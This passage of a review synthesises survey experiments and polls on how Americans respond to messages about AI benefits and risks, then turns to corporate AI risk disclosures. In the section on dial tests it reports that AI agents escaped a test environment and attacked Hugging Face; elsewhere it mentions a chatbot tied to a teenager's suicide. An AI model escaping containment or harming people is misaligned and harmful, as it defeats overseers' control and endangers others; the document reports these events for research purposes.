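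The social amplification of risk framework is hard to prove wrong because a small incident that causes an outcry counts as amplification, and a large one that passes unnoticed counts as attenuation. To be useful, the framework would have to predict which incidents will be amplified or attenuated before the public reacts.

### Data that would separate the theories

Several of these theories lead to conflicting predictions about the same experiment. Researchers could give a random half of their participants a text about AI discovering medicines, with no mention of danger, and then ask everyone how risky AI is. If people judge risk by their general feeling about AI, those who read the text should see less risk. If they judge benefit and risk separately, the text should make no difference. If they see the discoveries as a sign of AI's power, they should see more risk. Asking the same people about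 both using and regulating AI would also show whether they base those two decisions on different beliefs.

Researchers could test two of the other theories against each other by giving people balanced information about AI. If people worry about AI because it is unfamiliar, those who learn more should become calmer whatever their politics. Individualists and egalitarians should instead move apart in their views if Kahan is right. Researchers would need to measure values before participants read anything, and include statements with opposite meanings so that people who tend to agree with any statement don't distort the result.

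Testing whether distrust causes fear of AI or fear causes distrust requires data on the same people over time. Suppose an AI company has a serious accident. If distrust causes fear, people should first lose confidence in the company and then come to see AI in general as more dangerous, and the views of those who never heard of the company's role should change less. If fear causes distrust, the order should be reversed. Interviews a few months apart might miss the order, because both changes could happen within days.

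The best way to test social amplification would be to compare incidents that did similar damage but received very different amounts of coverage. But editors choose stories they expect to alarm people, so a widely reported incident might have frightened the public anyway, for the reasons Slovic identified.

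## Experiments that set benefit messages against risk messages

Reading a few hundred words about AI can change what people say about it minutes later. In experiments on the US public, messages about AI's risks have usually changed opinions more than messages about its benefits, and both have changed expectations more than views on regulation. Only one of the research teams discussed below surveyed people again weeks later, and it detected no effect on policy views at that point.

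In the US experiments on benefits and risks, researchers randomly assigned people to read a favourable account of AI, an unfavourable one or neither. Without the last group, the control group, we couldn't tell which message changed opinion more. Suppose 60% of those who read about benefits support AI, compared with 45% of those who read about risks. If support in the control group is 58%, the risk message lowered support by 13 points and the benefit message raised it by only 2. If it is 47%, the benefit message had the larger effect.

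### From one sentence to a speech

The earliest of these experiments used messages one sentence long. In March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues gave 1,936 US adults from a nationally representative panel a definition of AI (*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 2021). One group read only the definition. A second also read a "social progress" sentence saying that some people think AI can make us safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A third read the definition and a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". A fourth read the definition and both sentences in random order.

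Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one and 2.50 in the control group. The hopeful and frightening groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group.

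The team also showed some people pictures, which made no clear difference by themselves. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with pictures of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the frightening sentence with pictures of killer robots from films. Because these are the extremes of 16 combinations, with about 120 people in each, chance probably exaggerates the gap.

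Palm and colleagues tried much longer messages. The 1,330 people whose opinions they analysed from May 2024 were the experiment's control group and read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 people read a 426-word mock news article about how AI would improve medical diagnosis, make work more efficient, tailor lessons to each pupil and make streets safer through facial recognition. A further 877 read an article of similar length about the dangers of AI in the same areas, including the risk that students would no longer learn to write.

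The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that could not exclude anyone in the control group. If people who spend little time on an article also have different views of AI, the exclusions made the three groups less comparable.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used political speeches instead. Just before the 2024 US presidential election, they surveyed 3,979 Americans and 7,439 people in Germany and Italy. Some read a speech by an invented politician who said that automation and AI would create jobs and raise productivity. Others read a speech warning of fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and a third group read a speech that combined both. Each speaker promised policies to match. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing, so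 they paid it more attention than most voters would. The study is a discussion paper and has not been peer reviewed.

The messages in the fourth experiment were all about AI's effects on the environment. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta surveyed 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some read that AI could cut energy use and carbon emissions from buildings. Others read that AI's own demand for electricity could rival that of a country. Whether the text credited a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference.

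### Against a control group

The table gives the difference between each group of readers and the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Experiment | Outcome and scale | Benefit message | Risk message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Support for AI (0 to 4) | +0.09* | −0.09* |
| Palm and colleagues | AI will have good effects on jobs, health care and other areas (1 to 7) | +0.40 | −0.80 |
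| Palm and colleagues | AI's benefits outweigh its risks (1 to 7) | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Palm and colleagues | Federal regulation of AI is important (1 to 7) | No significant effect | +0.21 |
| Battiston and colleagues, US sample | Politicians should intervene on automation and AI (percentage points) | −5.7 | +6.3 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI will be good for the environment (−100 to 100) | +20.5 | −29.4 |
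| Brodeur and colleagues | AI will be good for humanity (−100 to 100) | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI companies need stricter environmental rules (−100 to 100) | −4.2* | +5.4 (borderline) |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Government should subsidise AI-enabled heating and cooling (−100 to 100) | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Palm and colleagues found the clearest imbalance. Their risk article changed expectations of AI's effects twice as much as their benefit article did, and it changed judgements of benefits against risks nearly three times as much. It also made people less confident that science can solve problems and more inclined to say that scientists should understand the dangers before releasing more AI. The benefit article changed neither opinion. (The paper also gives 0.24 and −0.67 as the effects on support for developing AI. Such an exact match with the figures for benefits against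 risks may be a copying error.)

In the environmental experiment, the risk text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while the benefit text did not make them more hopeful. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the benefit text was about technology for efficient buildings, while the risk text was about AI more broadly, including ChatGPT. But the benefit text did have some effect beyond buildings, because people who read it also became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription.

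The imbalance varies by country. The two speeches had almost equal and opposite effects on Americans. In Italy, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points, while the optimistic one left it unchanged. In Germany, neither had a clear effect.

People may give bad news more weight than good news, or the risk texts may have been better arguments. Palm and colleagues' favourable article listed facial recognition among AI's benefits, which readers who dislike surveillance could have counted against AI. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a benefit text and a risk text that other people had already rated as equally convincing.

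### How large the effects are

These teams used different scales, so the raw numbers can't be compared directly. The usual solution is to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the answers. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, the average for the hopeful sentence was 2.59 − 2.41 = 0.18 points above the average for the frightening one. The standard deviation within those groups was about 0.92, and 0.18 ÷ 0.92 is roughly 0.2. (The paper itself gives 0.17.)

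Turning this into a percentage of people requires assuming that opinions of AI follow a bell-shaped normal curve, that people say they support AI when their opinion is above a fixed cut-off, and that a message moves everyone by the same amount. According to Palm and colleagues, 58% of the control group in the earlier experiment supported developing AI. Under these assumptions, the cut-off is 0.2 standard deviations below the average.

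The hopeful sentence raised the average by about 0.1 standard deviations, to 0.3 above the cut-off, so 62% of people would be expected to fall above the cut-off. The frightening sentence lowered the average by the same amount, to 0.1 above the cut-off, so the expected share is 54%. The predicted gap is therefore eight percentage points.

The actual figures were 59% and 55%, a gap of four points. Chance could explain the difference, since each group had only about 500 people. The percentages also come from one question, while the scale combined three. Still, a converted figure like this is best treated as a rough guide.

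A message with the same effect on the scale can win fewer supporters where opinion is already lopsided. If only 10% of people supported AI, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise support to about 14%.

### Expectations and policy

Risk messages increase support for government action only slightly. Brodeur and colleagues don't report standard deviations, but their standard errors imply one of about 50 points for the question on stricter environmental rules. The 5.4-point increase in support is therefore about 0.1 standard deviations, while the same text lowered expectations for the environment by about 0.5. A similar calculation for Palm and colleagues gives effects of about 0.1 standard deviations on support for regulation and 0.4 on views of whether benefits outweigh risks. Across all three countries in the experiment with speeches, the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention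 by 6.7 points from a base of 64%, or nearly 0.2 standard deviations under the normal-curve assumption.

Evidence that benefit messages reduce demand for regulation is weaker. Palm and colleagues found no such effect. The abstract of the environmental study reports one, but the 4.2-point drop was not statistically significant, even on a lenient test that looked only for a change in the predicted direction. The best evidence is the 5.7-point fall in demand for regulation among Americans who read the optimistic speech.

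That fall is hard to interpret because the question, "Should politicians intervene on automation/AI?", doesn't specify what they would do. The optimistic speaker promised policies to *promote* AI, so someone who agreed could reasonably have answered yes. When Battiston and colleagues asked about particular policies, all three speeches slightly raised support for constraints on big technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Merely thinking about the subject may have made people more supportive of policy in general.

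The largest effect on support for a policy came when the message closely matched the proposal. People who had just read that AI could save energy in buildings became 15 points more favourable to subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling. This suggests that a company seeking a subsidy would do better to describe what the subsidy would buy than to praise AI in general.

None of the speeches made people more willing to sign a petition. Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three real petitions, one for each point of view. Among Americans, the optimistic and the combined speeches each lowered the share willing to sign any of them by about five percentage points. The pessimistic speech had no clear effect on willingness to sign, even though it had increased demand for intervention. Across the three countries, 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% actually did.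 The researchers could not link those signatures to the speech each person had read, so they could measure the speeches' effects only on intentions to sign.

### Changing the words but not the claim

Critics worry that describing AI as if it were a person, with words such as "think" and "decide", makes readers overestimate what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this between January and May 2026 in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 718 Americans from Prolific seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about the language models behind chatbots or about the systems that recommend films and products. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them.

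Before and after reading, participants answered questions about subjects including loss of control, job replacement and AI's effect on society. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two versions, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive. A small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading such language.

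Another 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of its effect on society became clearly more negative. Their confidence in safety testing also fell, but the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop. This group had no control group of its own. Even so, the contrast suggests that, in a single sitting, a text's claims affect opinion more than whether it makes AI sound human.

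Wording did matter in a German study that measured a different outcome, trust in AI as a source of scientific information. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, had 862 people read about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Trust was higher when the article emphasised progress instead of risk, and higher again when it described the chatbot as precise and objective. In a second experiment, 868 people read a framed article about AI and labour shortages and then used a chatbot. The framing affected their opinions of the chatbot only by changing how afraid they felt.

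Every article in the German study emphasised either progress or risk, so the study can't show whether talk of progress raised trust or talk of risk lowered it.

### Hearing both sides

Framing is thought to work by changing how much weight people give to things they may already believe. Suppose a woman scores AI's medical benefits at +2 and its threat to jobs at −3. If she weights them equally, her overall opinion is (0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 3) = −0.5. An article about cures gives her no immediate reason to think about layoffs, so it might raise the weight on medicine to 0.7 and her opinion to (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 3) = +0.5. An article about layoffs might do the reverse and lower her opinion to −1.5. If she reads both and they are equally strong, the weights return to 0.5 and her opinion to −0.5, even though either article alone would have moved it by a full point.

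The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman call this situation *competitive framing*. According to Bingaman and colleagues' summary of their work, a single frame can shift opinion in its direction, while opposing frames can cancel each other out. Not every later study agrees, but if cancellation is common, an experiment that shows people only one message will overestimate that message's effect in a public debate.

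The evidence on AI is limited. People who read both 2020 sentences averaged 2.55, close to the control group's 2.50. This is consistent with the sentences cancelling each other out, but each had so little effect alone that there was hardly anything to cancel.

The speech that combined hopes and fears raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points across the three countries, closer to the effect of the pessimistic speech (+6.7) than to that of the optimistic one (−2.6). Perhaps the warnings influenced people more than the hopes did. But the speaker also promised "thoughtful interventions", which may have made intervention sound sensible. Among Americans alone, the increase was 2.8 points and could be due to chance.

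Listeners might trust a politician who admits that both sides have a point because that seems fair, but when two politicians contradict each other, they might ignore the one from the other party. To test for this difference, researchers would have to give the same people separate messages from opposing speakers and vary who spoke first.

Real audiences also choose much of what they hear. Battiston and colleagues found that the speeches mostly weakened people's existing views. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Outside an experiment, each group would probably be the least likely to seek out the message that affected it.

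### Two months later

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. Those who had read different speeches no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in their support for any particular policy.

At first, demand for intervention was about nine points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. The follow-up had roughly 750 people in each group, so the researchers would very probably have noticed a gap of that size if it had lasted, but they could have missed one of two or three points. Only about a quarter of the original participants took part again. In the meantime, the US election and the collapse of the German government had given them other things to think about, and two in five had read at least one article about automation or AI.

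The team's explanation is that the speeches mainly brought certain considerations to mind, and earlier research suggests that this kind of effect fades faster than the effect of learning a new fact. If so, the effect of an article about an unfamiliar medical discovery or an actual accident might last longer than that of a politician's general promise or warning. The other experiments can't settle this because participants read the material and answered the questions in the same session.

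Lasting changes in opinion do happen, as when American concern about AI jumped in 2023, but that jump took months. An experiment that imitated it would have to send people both benefit and risk messages repeatedly over several weeks, then interview them again well after the last one.

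## Tests of which messages move which audiences

People who want restraint on AI disagree about which dangers to talk about. Some warn of extinction. Others think such warnings distract from biased decisions, deepfakes and lost jobs, and some add that this suits technology companies. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* voiced this worry before ChatGPT came out. The journal *Nature* made the same argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

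### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across topics.

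Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a result that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating and scale | February (US) | May (US and UK) | June (US) |
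|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Present harms are likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Present harms would matter a lot (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and mostly did not make them take present harms less seriously. The exception was a 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so a stricter standard makes sense for claiming an effect. But a stricter standard also makes it easier to dismiss a real effect, which matters here because the claim is that the headlines don't distract people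 from present harms.

The June experiment is more reassuring because it was larger and found a small rise instead of a drop. Its p-value implies that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely. Only the May experiment included Britons, who may have reacted differently.

"Does not distract" therefore means that reading a few headlines about extinction does not reliably make people less worried about present harms. Participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)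 concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle whether funding and regulators' attention are affected.

News coverage provides some evidence on that wider question. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting from 27 countries and found that existential risk made up a small part of the coverage. It was the fourth most common type of AI risk covered in Europe and the fifth elsewhere. Stories about extinction have evidently not pushed present harms out of the news, though a few meetings between officials and company heads could matter more than thousands of articles.

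### Which warnings people say would move them

A popular message may persuade nobody. If 80% of voters want an off switch for AI both before and after they see an advertisement, the advertisement has not changed the level of support. A test shows persuasion only if people's answers differ from those of a control group or from their own earlier answers. Even people who agree with a message may not act on it. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people said they would sign a petition than signed one.

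Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which warnings would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, *maximum difference scaling* (MaxDiff), makes people choose between messages they might all rate 8 out of 10 on an ordinary scale.

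Jobs scored highest, children second, and existential risk lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups.

MaxDiff can rank messages but can't show that any of them works. In a simple version of the scoring, if people see a message 100 times and pick it as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 15 times, it scores +25. People pick a worst message every time they pick a best one, so the scores average around zero. One of the six themes must come first and another last, whether all of them would get people to phone their representative or none would.

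Each theme was tested with only three messages, so the results also depend heavily on wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. The extinction theme might also have scored better with three different messages. Although the jobs theme scored best, people in focus groups rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter. They cared about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain.

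Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to engage the public on AI risk. All four want public pressure for regulation, so they have a reason to want an accurate ranking, since a campaign built on the wrong message would waste their money. However, Seismic's earlier research had already pointed to jobs and relationships, and the paper presents the test as validating an argument it has already made.

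### Fear of death and the arithmetic of doubling

To explain why extinction would be a weak message, Trippenbach and colleagues rely partly on *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death cause anxiety and that people reduce it by defending their self-esteem and worldview. On this account, someone who hears that AI could kill everyone will tend to avoid or reject the message.

They also cite *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI capability doubles every four months. After two years it has doubled six times and is 64 times as great. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months as it did in the first four would guess seven times as great. A forecast of rapid AI takeover could seem absurd to that person even if its assumptions about growth were right.

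The third reason is the *self-reference effect*, people's tendency to remember information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Most people can do this with messages about jobs or children, but nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

The researchers acknowledge that they are inferring this from other fields and have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. Their results also fit terror management theory poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction bring death to mind too, and they did better than messages about extinction. Their main example of a story that caught the public's attention is the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The theory is about people's fear of their *own* death, so these cases don't refute it, but the self-reference effect explains them more easily.

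Exponential growth bias has a similar difficulty as an explanation. It should also weaken warnings of mass unemployment, at least when those depend on rapid progress, yet the jobs message ranked first. A simpler explanation is that people find extinction hard to believe. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harms as less likely than present ones, which would make extinction a weak message even if thinking about death bothered no one. An experiment could separate these explanations by describing the same AI failure to all participants but mentioning deaths to only half.

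### What a real incident changed

If people dismiss catastrophic risk because it seems unreal, a real incident should change how they respond. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research firm Engagious was running *dial tests* that summer, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

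In late July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm used the Hugging Face attack instead. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer saw warnings of catastrophic risk as scaremongering.

This suggests that catastrophic messages are weak partly because they lack examples. Companies' own warnings seem to be a poor substitute for an example, at least among conservatives. This doesn't contradict the MaxDiff ranking, because the script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, so nobody heard about catastrophe alone, and people can find a danger plausible without acting on it.

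The size of the change is impossible to judge because Engagious published no group sizes or dial scores and also rewrote other parts of the script between rounds, for instance by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. It named no sponsor, but the project set out to lead listeners from present worries to catastrophic ones and then to regulation, so whoever paid for it presumably wanted regulation. In July, however, participants supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which weakens the case for that sequence.

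### Agreement before the attack

Majorities already favoured oversight in June, a month before the attack. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. Support was lowest for federal national-security testing and highest for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of framing alone.

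The questions about data centers are a cleaner test because the wording of the ban stayed the same. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a local data center with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative came with safety rules and protections for jobs. As in the polls about pausing AI, the strictest option was less popular when people could choose a milder one.

The AI Policy Institute also found that 86% of respondents agreed with a statement that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Respondents did not have to weigh any downsides, and their agreement does not show that the statement persuaded them.

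The institute calls its research independent, though the report's title suggests that it favors one side. It published its full questions and results, so critics can check them. Its sample came from opt-in panels, and the figures by age look doubtful. The survey found that 41% of people aged 18 to 34 and 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. In Pew's random sample from the same month, the youngest and oldest adults were only four points apart. The two surveys used different questions and age groups, but these differences are probably too small to explain such different patterns.

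### Tests by advocates and partisans

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to change public discussion of social issues, describes a stronger design in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). In three experiments, it randomly assigned 7,867 US adults to read a short message or none. The messages were about bias, such as the claim that AI can amplify society's existing prejudices. The experiments did not compare messages about extinction with messages about jobs.

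The work came out in May 2026, but the experiments ran between July 2022 and March 2023, so they can't show how people respond after the layoffs and incidents of 2026. The institute also gives some weight to "marginal" effects, those with a p-value below 0.10. It tested many messages on many outcomes, and about one comparison in ten would pass that test by chance even if no message had any effect. The institute aims to find messages that advocates can use, which influences the messages it tests but doesn't make the randomised comparisons less valid.

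Party politics can influence the choice even more. Blue Rose Research (2026), Democratic strategist David Shor's polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people in March and tested a political advertisement. According to ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), in the script, AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and the firm measured how far the advertisement moved voters towards Democratic candidates. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, objects that no credible research supports the 75% figure. It also complains that the firm led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave less prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%).

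ITIF has an interest in making concern about AI look exaggerated, but its objection to the advertisement is sound. A test like this shows how well a frightening number persuades people when nobody challenges it, but in an election the other side would challenge it.

### The case for faster development

Published tests of the opposite, optimistic message are much harder to find. The most obvious sponsor would be Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes one of its leaders promising a national framework that creates jobs, "wins the race against China" and protects children. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) reports that the PAC and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, are also promoting AI's economic benefits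 to voters.

Neither group appears to have published a test of these messages. They may well have run private ones, since campaigns with large advertising budgets have good reason to test their ads. The lack of published tests doesn't show that the messages failed, because a group that found a winning argument would have just as much reason to keep it from its opponents.

Most of the public evidence comes from people who favour restraint. Engagious tested a "techno-optimistic" script and found that participants did not believe its claims about health, longevity, food and the economy. They also rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. But the firm was testing the script as the opposition's message, so it had little reason to make it as persuasive as possible. A modest claim about earlier cancer diagnosis might do much better than a promise of exponential improvement,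 especially since medical research is the area where Americans are most hopeful about AI.

The industry's message also did badly in two forced-choice questions. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 69% preferred a focus on safety review and 19% a focus on AI's opportunities. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes a Blue Rose question in which respondents chose between help for workers who lose their jobs to AI and incentives for companies to outcompete the world. Gizmodo reports that the pitch for growth did poorly. However, the pollsters attached a drawback to the incentives in a clause beginning "even if".

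A favourable message can work in some conditions. In two preregistered experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for "socially good" AI, but a company can't count on the public to put its products in that category.

None of these studies tests the argument about China on its own, and that argument could help either side. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future uses it to argue for light regulation. Yet 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's survey supported export controls on AI, which restrict companies. Some conservative men in the dial tests worried that US rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of those men wanted a binding international agreement.

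### Getting people to act

People who support AI oversight don't necessarily consider AI an important issue. In *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which Blue Rose Research produced for the coalition America Is All In, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance, although it was rising faster than any other.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that worry about jobs and children will lead to laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. A chatbot's role in a suicide, for example, might persuade legislators to require safety tests before release, outside audits and legal liability. Once regulators have those powers, they could use them against more serious dangers. The researchers admit that legislators might instead set an age limit for chatbots and do nothing more. Their survey provides no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

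A better test of mobilisation would record what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of chatbot persuasion on other issues, treats attitudes and actions as separate outcomes. In one strategy, the chatbot gets people to plan when, where and how they will act, because people often fail to act on good intentions. Researchers could add this step to a message about AI and jobs, then count how many people contact their representative.

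### Officials, experts and a lecture audience

Evidence on elite audiences is limited. For *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias interviewed 65 AI experts and government officials in the European Union and the United States, and then randomly assigned 1,310 people to read about disinformation, job loss or children's safety online. Reading about disinformation or children's safety influenced conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. Liberals already supported regulation more, so their support had less room to grow.

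The study covers policymakers, advisers, regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public, but the reported results combine these groups, so they can't show whether a minister responds like a voter. An official who already follows AI closely may learn nothing from a short text, and one who doesn't may still have to consider party policy and lobbyists before acting on it.

AI experts barely changed their views in the one experiment that tested them separately. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Each read one of four texts, including a summary of the risks by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that did not mention existential risk. They rated statements such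 as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not significantly.

Field suggests that experts hold coherent world views and defend them, but the sample is too small to tell. Only 87 people finished, or about 22 per text, and comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but could still miss a modest effect.

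The survey also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research were less worried, and Field takes this as a reason to teach them its basic concepts. But the worry may come first, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. A fellowship programme that includes AI safety researchers funded the work, and those researchers made up about 9% of the sample.

Opinions shifted more in a Harvard University audience that came to hear Nate Soares argue that advanced AI would probably cause human extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the survey results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both surveys.

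The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because the average rose by only about six points and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority started at 93%, so it had little room to rise.

People who choose to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical of Harvard, let alone of the public. Only eight of the 89 were faculty members or academic researchers. The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an hour of argument and knew what answer the speaker hoped for. The speaker also co-wrote the study and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about this risk. The answers were anonymous, which reduces the pressure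 on the audience but doesn't address the authors' interest in the result.

The differences within the audience are more informative than the average. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The experts' initial estimates were not clearly higher than the newcomers', so prior agreement alone doesn't explain the difference. The experts may have heard the argument before and made up their minds, or known better objections. Ten people are too few to show which, but in either case, a message that persuades newcomers may do little to persuade the specialists who advise governments.

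## What companies tell investors about AI's promise and its risks

Most large American companies now list AI among the risks to their business, and most also discuss it when they present their results. A company can do both without contradicting itself, and US law even encourages companies to do so, because a written warning helps protect an executive who makes a hopeful forecast.

### Calls, annual reports and the law

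Most large listed companies in the US hold an *earnings call* every quarter. The chief executive and the head of finance describe the latest results, then take questions from analysts at banks and investment firms. No law requires the call, and the executives choose what to emphasise. They want investors to buy and keep the company's shares, so they have good reason to talk about how much money AI will earn or save the company.

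Lawyers have much more influence over the annual report, which US companies file on *Form 10-K* with the markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) explains that the report includes a section on *risk factors*, the most significant dangers to the company or its shares. A false or incomplete report can lead to SEC action, shareholder lawsuits or even criminal charges. The SEC has no rules specific to AI, according to The Pomerantz Monitor's *The Impact of AI on Corporate Risk Reporting* (2026), so companies follow the general ones.

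The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as they identify them as forecasts and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. On a call with investors, an executive can give those warnings by referring listeners to the risk factors in the annual report.

Suppose an insurer's chief executive predicts that AI will cut the cost of handling claims by 20%, and the annual report warns that the company's AI tools may make mistakes or fail to save money. If the company doesn't achieve the savings and its share price falls, it can use the warning as a defence in court. The warning would not help if she had said that AI already handled nine in ten claims when staff were handling most of them, because that is a statement about the present.

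Regulators call this kind of exaggeration *AI-washing*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that the SEC has fined companies for false or misleading claims about AI. The companies it has charged include Presto Automation, which sells technology to restaurants. Shareholders have also sued companies for saying too little about the risks of their AI. Disclosing another risk factor is an easy precaution against both kinds of legal trouble.

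### More talk of both kinds

FactSet, a financial data company, searches for the term "AI" in the earnings calls of companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest US companies. Butters (2026), in *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing “AI”*, found it in 337 calls about the first quarter of 2026, the most in at least ten years. For the second quarter of earlier years, FactSet counted 180 companies in 2023, 210 in 2024 (Butters, 2024), and 287 in 2025 (Butters, 2025).

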